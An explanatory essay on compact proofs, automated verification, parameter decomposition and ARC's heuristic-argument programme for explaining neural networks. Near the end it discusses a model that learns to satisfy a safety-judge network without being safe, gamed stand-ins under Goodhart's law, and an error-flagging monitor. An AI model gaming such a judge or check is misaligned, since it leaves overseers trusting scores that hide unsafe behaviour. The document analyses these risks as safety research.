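If a proof needs only structure, a program should be able to find that structure in a network and pass it to a checker without anyone interpreting it. Automation was an early goal of research on compact proofs. The slides of Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) list a "trustworthy, automated pipeline" for discovering explanations as one reason to want a measure of their quality.

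### A proof from a dictionary of features

Gross told Filan in 2025 that crosscoders excited him because their output is already close to a proof. To train one, researchers run a language model on many texts and, for each token, join the vectors from all layers into one long vector. They then train a small network to rebuild this vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, has its own direction in every layer. The main dictionary in *Interactions between crosscoder features* has 1,536 features, of which about 20 are active on a typical token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and uses no labels.

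The planned proof covers the texts in a given dataset, not every possible text. It puts an upper limit on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Write u for the strengths of the features at one token, and Rₗu for the crosscoder's reconstruction of layer l. The proof then works as follows:

1. It includes u for every token in the dataset. Finding these numbers takes a full run of the model, but that is part of the search and doesn't count towards the length. A wrong u can only loosen the bound.
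2. The checker works out what the loss would be if the crosscoder were exactly right. It converts the reconstruction of the last layer straight into logits, which skips the layers in between.
3. At the first layer, the checker measures how far the reconstruction is from the token's real vector. This distance is ε₀.
4. The checker follows the error from layer to layer, using

εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(Rₗ₋₁u) − Rₗu‖

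Here fₗ is the function that layer l computes, and Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The term with Kₗ carries the old error forward. The other term is the new error, which is the gap between the layer's output on the reconstruction and the crosscoder's prediction.

Calculating the new error separately for every token would mean running every layer on every token, which is brute force. If the features never affected one another, the checker could run each feature through the network once and add up the results. But features interact at the nonlinear units, so the proof has to put an upper bound on how much they interact.

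It does this by picking out the feature that contributes most to each neuron and treating the others as errors. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 5 from its strongest feature, −1 from another and 0.5 from a third. Its output is 4.5, and the strongest feature alone would give 5. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the checker can bound the change from ignoring the two weaker features at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The real change is 0.5, because the two contributions partly cancel.

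### What the plan costs and what it delivers

Gross expected the checker to compare features in pairs, so the compute it needs would grow with the compute for one run of the model times the square of the number of features. Brute force takes the compute for one run times the number of tokens in the dataset. Gross hadn't put numbers into the formula when he spoke to Filan, and said it would be at least slightly embarrassing if the crosscoder saved no compute.

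A rough calculation suggests that it would save a lot of computation in a small model. With 1,536 features, there are about 2.4 million ordered pairs, each requiring one run. Brute force would take about 420 million runs, assuming 200 tokens for each of the 2.1 million stories in the training data. The checker also has to compute logits for every token, but it can combine the dictionary with the output table beforehand. With 20 active features and 50,000 possible tokens, this takes about a million multiplications per token, compared with tens of millions for a full run. The advantage shrinks as the dictionary grows. A million features would require about a trillion runs, not far below the number of tokens in a large training set.

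The greater difficulty is the bound. Gross expected it to be vacuous unless there were almost as many features as data points, because the error limits compound from layer to layer. They also compounded in the max-of-four proofs that handled one matrix at a time.

The project's results support his view. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives non-vacuous bounds only within a single layer of neurons. The researchers have no complete treatment of attention and have not yet studied in detail the steps that rescale the vectors between layers.

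The researchers instead used the interaction error as a measurement. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies on average 30% of the total input to a neuron, counting positive and negative contributions alike. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with a reconstruction error about 20% higher. They also tested a middle layer with each neuron receiving only its strongest feature. An ordinary crosscoder then kept 10% of the performance it achieves with all its features, and one trained with a moderate penalty kept 63%.

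A program can make a description of a network easier to use in a proof by minimising a number. The researchers labelled the features only afterwards, to check that the penalty hadn't made them harder to interpret. They had GPT-4o describe each feature and then use the description to judge new examples. For the penalised crosscoder, GPT-4o correctly identified 88% of the examples where a feature was active and 92% of those where it wasn't, about the same as without the penalty.

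Most of these machine-found features can therefore be described in words, which gives some support to the idea that structure and concepts go together. But the descriptions cover only when a feature is active, not what the network does with it. The errors that ruin the bound come from how features combine and what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which the descriptions leave out.

### Cutting up the weights

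A crosscoder divides a network's activity into parts, whereas parameter decomposition divides its weights. Gross told Filan that, along with crosscoders, an early version of parameter decomposition called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) came closest to a proof. Both try to cover the whole network on the whole dataset. Much other interpretability research explains one behaviour on a few inputs, and checking such an explanation can take about as much work as running the network on those inputs.

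APD was expensive because every part had as many numbers as the entire network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a cheaper version that splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into pieces, but it chooses them by size. Parameter decomposition chooses them by their effect on the network's output, and it can use more pieces than the matrix has rows.

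*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The training procedure looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering on any one input. Weakening or deleting the remaining pieces, in any combination, must not change the output much. Only deleting them all at once would be too weak a test, because two pieces with large effects might cancel.

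The program has too many combinations to try every one, so it searches for harmful ones and trains the pieces to withstand them. This resembles worst-case replacement, except that the search doesn't prove the bad cases it finds are the worst.

The procedure started with 38,912 pieces and ended up using about 10,000, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. Applying 205 rank-one pieces takes fewer than 800,000 multiplications, compared with about 28 million for the full weight matrices. The researchers could also interpret many of the pieces afterward. For example, two pieces in an attention layer together detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

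To turn this into a proof, one would have to show that the other 9,800 or so pieces do no harm. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by searching longer for harmful combinations. They measured harm as KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model makes the same predictions as the original.

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
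| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability, whatever the text, would score at most 10.8. So after 160 steps the search has made the model worse than that, and a bound that allowed for every combination would be vacuous.

The researchers argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, and a proof doesn't strictly need it. Every piece of the real network has its full strength, so the proof only has to limit the effect of that one combination. But the obvious way to do that is to compute the effect for each token, which takes at least as much work as running the model.

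Even a perfect decomposition would only shorten each run. To reduce the number of runs, a proof also has to group inputs. Some language models already have shorter runs by design. Gross pointed out to Filan that DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 40 billion of its 600 to 700 billion weights on any one token, so even its brute-force proof is comparatively short.

### Verifiers that use no explanation

Automatic verifiers check whole groups of inputs at once without an explanation of how the network works. A user specifies a range of inputs and an unwanted output, and the program tries to prove that no input in the range produces that output. Gross summarized the earlier methods as interval propagation and case analysis.

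Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in a network. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum. The true maximum is 1 because the terms can't both be positive, but interval propagation doesn't use this fact, since it bounds each term separately.

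Case analysis recovers the lost information. If x is positive, the second term is zero and the sum is x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the sum is −x. The maximum is 1 in both cases, so the bound is exact. But every ReLU may need two cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

A ReLU needs no split if its input stays positive, or stays negative, over the whole range. This happens often when the range is small. The program can thus find structure, namely that part of the network behaves the same way for all these inputs, without anyone interpreting what that part represents.

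Verifiers can also cover wide ranges of input values when a network has few inputs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to prove properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. People chose the properties, but they didn't have to tell Reluplex how the networks work.

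### Circuits that come with a guarantee

More recently, researchers have used verifiers to find explanations. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is supposed to be responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually test one on a sample of inputs by overwriting all the other components with constants. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample with a guarantee that

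‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a set distance of the sample images, where δ is the largest difference they allow. To check this, they feed the same input to the network and to a copy reduced to the circuit, and ask a verifier whether the outputs can ever differ by more than δ. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the guarantee still holds.

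They tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and on one that processes images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components are neurons for MNIST and image filters for the others. For comparison, they ran the same search with ordinary sampling and then checked whether the resulting circuits held throughout the region.

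| Images | Components, sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that hold | Components, certified circuit | Time to find certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold throughout the region by construction. Sampling takes less than a second, but most of the circuits it finds fail somewhere in the region, even though a few more components would have prevented this. Other explanations that researchers have tested only on samples may fail in the same way.

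Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits while letting the removed components take any values they would have for inputs in the region, instead of holding them constant. This is closer to worst-case replacement, though it excludes values that no such input could produce. Circuits found by fixing the other components at zero or at their average values passed this test in only 33% to 63% of cases.

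Removing components one at a time doesn't always lead to the smallest circuit. Suppose one component outputs y, two others both output x, and the network combines them so that the two copies of x cancel. Removing either copy changes the answer, so the search stops with three components, although removing both would leave a correct circuit with one. The researchers proved that their search avoids this problem when the guarantee is monotonic, meaning that adding components never breaks it. They also gave conditions under which combining the two kinds of certificate ensures monotonicity.

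Unlike an accuracy bound, these guarantees establish only that the circuit agrees with the network near the chosen images, not that either gives the right answer. Each batch of images gets its own circuit. The circuit also doesn't shorten the proof the way the explanation in a compact proof does. It adds work for the verifier, because certifying the circuit means analysing it together with the full network.

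### What people still had to supply

A useful test of whether a proof depends on human interpretation is whether somebody had to work out how the particular network computes its answers. If a general method also counted as a human-supplied idea, every automated proof would depend on one, because people wrote all of these programs.

Short proofs about a neural network's behavior on small regions of input space don't require human understanding. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each can be up to three shades lighter or darker, there are 7⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or more than 10⁶⁶². Nobody could run a network on all of them, but a verifier can often settle a question about the whole set in minutes without using any concept of a digit or a pen stroke.

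Automatic methods have a much weaker record on proofs about performance over all inputs, or over a large and varied dataset. Wu and colleagues' verifier for permutation networks gets its explanations from automatic clustering, but people had to discover what kind of structure to look for. Crosscoders and parameter decomposition don't need that discovery, but neither has produced a non-vacuous bound for a whole language model. None of these methods has yet shortened a proof of overall accuracy without a person first explaining the network.

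This is only weak evidence that short proofs need concepts. Researchers have named many features of language models, and they haven't obtained non-vacuous bounds from those either. Error terms are the obstacle in both cases, and naming a feature doesn't make its errors smaller.

An AI system could also write the whole proof, including the general argument. Gross preferred compact proofs as a goal for such a system because they are hard to fake. By contrast, he told Filan, it was hard to tell how far to trust the labels in an OpenAI project that used one language model to label another's neurons. The proofs would have to be machine-checkable. Gross thought that the models of early 2025 were already nearly good enough to write routine proofs about software, and that the remaining obstacles were mostly engineering. One obstacle is the speed of proof checkers. His doctoral thesis includes a proof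 that would have taken more than 4 million years to check.

AI systems have since found and formalised proofs of famous conjectures, so they could presumably design a better program for the max-of-four networks. One could give such a system only the weights and the definition of a correct answer, and see how short a proof it finds.

A language model's success would show that people don't have to supply the explanation. It would be weaker evidence that concepts are unnecessary, because the model has learned human concepts from human writing. Even if the tokens were arbitrary symbols, the model might detect that they are ordered and use the concept of order in its search. A verifier can't do this, so its proofs are clearer evidence that structure alone can be enough, although verifiers have so far worked only for small regions or networks with few inputs.

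## Can arguments that treat the noise as random replace proofs?

A proof has to assume the worst case for everything it doesn't explain, so error terms cause both handwritten and automatic proofs about larger networks to fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that supported the work on the max-of-four networks, wants to drop this assumption. Its researchers develop *heuristic arguments*, which are estimates derived from a network's weights. These estimates assume that unexplained quantities are unrelated, and people can revise them when they find a relation.

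### Presuming independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule behind such estimates. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the default guess for their average product is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Suppose a calculation adds 1,000 products xy, where x averages 3 and y averages 5. The default guess for the sum is 1,000 × 3 × 5 = 15,000. Now suppose someone notices that x is 4 and y is 7 in half of the products, and that x is 2 and y is 3 in the other half. The sum is then 500 × 28 + 500 × 6 = 17,000. The correction per product is 2, the covariance of x and y. A proof that used only the largest values, 4 and 7, could show only that the sum is at most 28,000.

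The difference is much larger for a chain of matrices. In the earlier example with random signs, the worst case was 32,768, but the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 0, with a typical error of about 181.

Treating the noise as random would have given an estimate of 1.31 for the largest difference in the noise of the real max-of-four network. The true value, 1.85, is too high to be chance, so the noise isn't exactly random there, but the estimate is far closer than the worst-case limit of 97.

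Gabriel Wu, a visitor at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimated the accuracy of the max-of-four model by roughly following the cubic proof but approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), his estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

### What an estimate gives up

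An estimate is not guaranteed to be correct. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If being a sum of two fourth powers is unrelated to being a fourth power, the chance of a solution for n = 4 is 2.8%. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, allowing for common factors lowers it to 1.4%, and two further corrections raise it to 2.2%.

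For n = 3, the same reasoning gives a 100% chance of a solution, but there is none. It fails because solutions for different numbers are related. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, so the estimate drops from 100% to zero.

A mistaken explanation does more damage in a heuristic argument than in a compact proof, where it can only lower the bound. A relation that nobody has noticed can make a heuristic estimate too high or too low, and the error can't be detected from the estimate alone.

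ARC accepts the loss of guarantees because it considers them unworkable for large networks in the long run. Its researchers point to the digits of π, which look random although nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time. Christiano and colleagues also describe a simulation of many colliding balls. Treating the balls as unrelated gives a simple forecast of how they spread out. Proving the forecast would mean ruling out every way the balls could organise themselves, including into something like life.

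### No coincidence without a reason

To justify trusting an estimate that might have missed something, the Alignment Research Center relies on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics doesn't happen without a reason. The center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns a restricted version of this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits in a way that can always be undone.

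When a random circuit scrambles strings of 3n bits, about 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros should produce outputs that also end in n zeros. It would be an extreme coincidence if none did. The conjecture is that some fast program accepts a reasonably short piece of advice for every circuit where this coincidence occurs, but accepts no advice for 99% of random circuits. The advice doesn't have to prove that the coincidence occurs, and humans don't have to be able to understand it.

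Some coincidences happen by chance and need no other explanation. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, explained in a discussion of the conjecture that 10 bits can specify any one of about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur by luck. His colleague Neyman reported that in experiments with small circuits, the structure responsible for the property was obvious at a glance. However, small circuits are the easy case, and the conjecture is about circuits of every size.

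### Counting surprise

ARC also needs a way to grade explanations that aren't proofs. In 2024, Hilton proposed surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a fact remains once one has an explanation of it. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left over

The first part counts how often something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason. Both parts are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss.

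Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Each row of the table adds an observation to the one above.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
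| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin toss. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing the gate reduces the surprise of each case to log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The last two observations together show that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. Since a statement or its negation is always true, no surprise is left, and this explanation is also a proof.

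ARC compares the two parts of surprise accounting to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. The two parts share a unit, so one can add them up and compare any two explanations by their totals, whereas compact proofs leave a trade-off between length and tightness. Proof length includes every arithmetic operation, but surprise accounting counts only checks that could have come out differently.

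Surprise accounting also provides a test for when to stop looking for a better explanation. If the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that went into producing the network, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A loose bound from a compact proof provides no such test. But deciding what counts as a coincidence takes judgement. In the online discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an ARC researcher conceded that much of the accounting remained "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

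### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't aim for explanations that people can understand. In the section "A non-human understanding" of *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC writes that networks will probably contain structures far too complex for a person to understand fully. An explanation would be written in a formal language, could be as large as the network, and "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". An algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate.

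Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, states that the programme's success should allow "human-legible" alignment methods. The methods could be human-legible, but the explanations in general can't be if ARC is right about how complex they will be. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

In ARC's sense, an explanation must use the structure responsible for the result, whether or not anyone can follow it. This applies the structure view to estimates instead of proofs. Christiano and colleagues contrast explanation with sampling. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it probably does so on nearly all inputs, but the test doesn't show why. The test would work just as well if someone had scrambled the circuit to hide how it works.

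### Competing with sampling

An explanation that no person will judge needs another standard, and since 2025 ARC has used random sampling. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any type of network, there is an estimator that takes the weights and advice roughly no longer than the weights, and does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The squared error of sampling with N runs of the network is typically the variance of the output divided by N, so this is the error the estimator has to match.

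The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that it never extrapolates from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and the advice suggests an average output of 0. The estimator runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it changes its estimate only for those hundred inputs. To reach 1, it would need advice that explains why the network always outputs 1.

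The first version of the principle had a loophole much like the one in compact proofs, because the advice could contain the right answer. To close it, ARC tests the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for the advice to list the answers.

Knowing the structure helps most with rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three unrelated failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the failures are unrelated can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

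### Wide random networks

The strongest result so far is about untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks made only of layers of neurons, with random weights and random inputs from a normal distribution. They estimated a network's average output without running it on any input.

Their method uses statistics called cumulants to summarize how the neurons in each layer vary, and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and second-order ones are their variances and covariances, like the correction of 2 in the sum of products. A third-order cumulant measures a relation among three neurons that their covariances miss. The method tracks cumulants up to a chosen order and leaves out most of the rest, so it treats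 neurons as independent except where it has calculated a relation.

The method calculates a cumulant more accurately when the same neuron appears in it more than once. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance doesn't, so the usual approximation would leave an error in these terms even in very wide networks.

For a network with n neurons per layer, reaching a typical error of ε by sampling takes about n²/ε² operations. The best version of the new method takes about n/ε², which is n times fewer. The researchers proved this only for very wide networks of fixed depth whose neurons compute polynomials, and only when the target error is small enough. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by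 a factor of more than 100.

It did even better on rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N samples take, the method sometimes came within 30% of probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, for which sampling is nearly useless.

In practice, the method often takes longer than sampling because the researchers didn't optimise it for real hardware. It also gets worse as networks get deeper. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since launched a public contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). One entrant found that a version of the method had more than ten times the error of plain sampling on the contest's 32-layer networks.

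The presumption of independence is also safest for a random network, because its weights really are unrelated. The network has learned nothing, so the estimator needs no advice. The result shows that one can estimate the effect of noise without bounding it, but it doesn't test whether an algorithm can use an unreadable explanation of something a network has learned.

### Very small trained networks

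The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released a set of trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases. *AlgZoo* describes three that ARC's researchers studied closely. Each reads a sequence of numbers one at a time and has to give the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far less computation than sampling |
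| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

The smallest network takes two numbers, so the second largest is the smaller one. The difference between its two logits is linear in each of six regions, which depend on the signs and relative sizes of the inputs. In four regions, the weights ensure the right answer. In the other two, the network multiplies the numbers by coefficients that agree to about one part in 2¹¹ and compares the results, so it errs only when the numbers are almost equal. The predicted error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which ARC thinks may match the selection done by training. By that standard, the researchers fully understand the network.

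They reached this result by checking the regions one by one, which isn't possible for much deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the network with 32 weights, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

In the network with 432 weights, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. Most of these neurons keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, though it uses 22 neurons. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own, and they couldn't explain how the approximation errors add up. They could put into words some of what they understood about the task and part of the network, but they couldn't use it to estimate the network's accuracy well.

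Martin Keane, an outsider who examined a network of this type, sorted its neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", but acknowledged that he did not fully understand the network. Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026) still described matching sampling on such networks as surprisingly difficult.

There is also some evidence from trained language models. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports experiments on estimating the chance of very rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity beat plain sampling, but searching for inputs that trigger the rare output worked better than both.

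### True arguments that mislead

Someone can mislead a heuristic estimator without saying anything false. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* gives the example of adding the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on through √120. Before any calculation, the estimator counts each digit as 4.5, so its estimate is 90. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and learning that the second is 4 brings it back to 90.

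The true sum is 78. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and a person who revealed only those would raise the estimate to 109.5. The estimate would then be further from the true sum, even though every revealed digit is correct. A proof doesn't have this weakness, because adding true statements can't make a valid bound false.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them. They want an estimator that, once given a good argument, stays near the right answer whatever other arguments it is given, but they don't know of one. ARC more recently proposed controlling where the arguments come from. A program would monitor the network's training and build up the explanation alongside it, using about as much computation as the training itself. The estimator would use this explanation without checking it. It would be accurate on average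 over many training runs, which is weaker than a guarantee about a particular network.

### Weights that aren't random

Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the same error, so they are likely to be related. ARC's researchers acknowledge that their method for random networks won't work unchanged on trained ones, because relations among many neurons at once can matter much more after training. They hope advice can identify which of these relations to track.

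Proponents argue that if the presumption of randomness fails, there must be a reason, which someone can add to the advice. This follows from the no-coincidence principle, but it makes the programme hard to refute, since any failure can be attributed to structure that nobody has found yet. The comparison with sampling is therefore important, because whether an estimator matches sampling on a given set of networks doesn't depend on how anyone explains a failure.

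The reason might also exist but be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could feasibly find the reason by studying them. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives this as a reason to watch the training and record each structure as it forms. It also says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice, and calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

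### Is there a definition to agree on?

People agree on what a valid proof is, but nobody has an equivalent standard for heuristic arguments. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and irrelevant arguments shouldn't change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" either, although the matching sampling principle depends on that term.

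ARC's researchers reply that their intuitions about the word are firm enough to guide research, and that they can easily measure error and computation in the meantime. That is reasonable for developing methods, but people who rely on an estimate to rule out a rare disaster would also need to know when to believe it, and knowing that a method beats sampling on average isn't enough for that.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, divides the programme into two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within a year.

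## What are human concepts needed for if the proof can do without them?

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about a network is true, but not that it is the theorem people needed, so somebody has to choose what to prove. For the max-of-four networks, this choice took one line, which scores an answer 1 if it equals the largest of the four inputs and 0 otherwise. Every proof still works if the numbers are replaced with arbitrary symbols, as long as the symbols have an order. Without an order, no input would be the largest, so there would be no correct answer to prove anything about.

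Nobody can write such a line for "never gives harmful advice".

### Turning a vague word into a scoring rule

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses harmful advice from a chatbot as an example of a requirement that is hard to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the conversation. "Take two more tablets" is fine for most people with a headache and dangerous for someone who has already reached the day's limit. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, even when they agree on the facts.

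A theorem about average performance needs a scoring rule that a computer can evaluate, so something exact has to replace a vague word such as "harmful". A list of forbidden phrases is exact, but it misses harm expressed in other words. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a stand-in may match human judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the stand-in, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

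The scoring rule can also be a second network. Suppose J is a language model that reads an answer and returns 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". The claim

E[ J(M(t)) ] ≥ b

is then as exact as the claim about the largest number, because J is a fixed function with fixed weights. No step of the proof depends on J being right about safety. Human concepts come in before the proof starts, when people train J on human language and judgements, and when somebody accepts its verdict as a stand-in for what they care about. Using J also makes the proof harder, since the error terms now have to pass through two networks.

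### Proving something weak on purpose

Filan suggested to Gross that it isn't obvious what to prove about large models, even if such proofs were possible. Gross thought this was a much smaller problem than the size of the models. In his view, the shorter a proof is, the less it matters that the theorem is a poor substitute for safety.

Gross suggested proving a very weak theorem, such as that another large model classifies the output as safe. This isn't an adequate definition of safety, but a sufficiently short proof would show which parts of the model are responsible for passing the test, and Gross hopes that the same parts matter for safety. People would learn this by reading the proof or from an automated process that translates it for them.

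Filan pointed out that this relies on short proofs carrying over from one theorem to another. Gross appealed to a general link between compression and generalisation. The permutation networks are a small test of whether they do. Wu and colleagues' explanation of those networks applies to both accuracy and loss, but their proof gave meaningful bounds only on accuracy. That is tolerable for Gross's purpose, since he wants the weak theorem for the sake of the explanation.

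He also gave an example of a weak theorem worth having for its own sake. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code in the browser could make it print, so the proof also rules out attacks that run arbitrary code. A proof that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule them out, because an attacker may be able to find the rare case.

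### Catastrophes on rare inputs

Filan worried that a model might do something catastrophic on a future input that is hard to find. A bound on how well the model predicts its training text doesn't cover such an input. Gross answered that one can enlarge the range of inputs to all sequences of tokens up to some length and use J to check whether any output is, for example, a recipe for a bomb. The range then includes dangerous inputs that nobody has thought of.

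An average over that range would be almost worthless, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A model could fail on every text ever written and still have an average score indistinguishable from 100%. The theorem has to cover every input, or at least give extra weight to the ones that resemble real text.

Even the toy networks are far from meeting this standard. The cubic proof's average bound of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers. A typical network gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, so no valid proof could rule out errors altogether. Gross's answer is right in principle, because a theorem about every input covers rare ones. But it requires the hardest kind of bound over the largest range of inputs, and nobody has even a non-vacuous average bound for a whole language model.

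### Answers that only look good

Filan's other worry was that a model might produce answers that only look good. Widening the range of inputs doesn't help, because those answers satisfy J too.

Gross replied that understanding what makes an answer look good gives people more control over the gap between looking good and being good. He wasn't very worried about the gap if little optimisation had gone into making an answer look good. Filan objected that a smart AI solving problems that people can't solve must be doing a lot of optimisation, however one explains it. Gross said that a compact proof would then give people a general understanding of optimisers far beyond what they have now. Merely describing the model as a loop that searches for an answer wouldn't make the proof compact. Filan concluded that a compact proof would be so powerful that he was now much more pessimistic about getting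 one, and Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

The closest equivalent of running arbitrary code in the browser example is a prompt that gives a user full control over what the model writes. Such a user could make the model write something that J rejects, so proving the weak theorem, that J never rejects anything, would rule out these prompts. But a model that has learned to satisfy J may never write anything that J rejects, and the theorem would then be true of it.

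Gross's reply therefore depends on someone reading the proof, and that reader needs more than structural insight. Suppose J approves of any medical advice that cites studies, whether or not the studies support it. A short proof might show that J approves whenever the activity along some direction v in the model is above 2, and that the activity is above 2 for every input in the range. A reader could check every line of this proof and still not know whether v tracks citations or sound advice. If they knew that it tracks citations, they would see the problem.

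Gross's intended use of the proof needs the human concept, even though the proof itself doesn't. His reply works if people can learn to name the structure after a machine has found it, as the teaching view claims. It is still only a hope that people can do this for a model's reasons for giving one answer over another.

### What people can do with structure they can't name

A bound can be proved without naming the structure the proof relies on, and for some purposes a bound is enough. Unnamed structure can also be used to detect possible errors. The cubic program lists, for each maximum and last token, the other tokens on which the max-of-four network is certain to be right. An operator could check each new sequence against these lists and raise an alarm if any of its tokens is missing, without knowing why. This would catch every error, but only about one alarm in sixty would be a real error,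 because on average about 4.7% of sequences would trigger the alarm, while the network is wrong on 0.08%.

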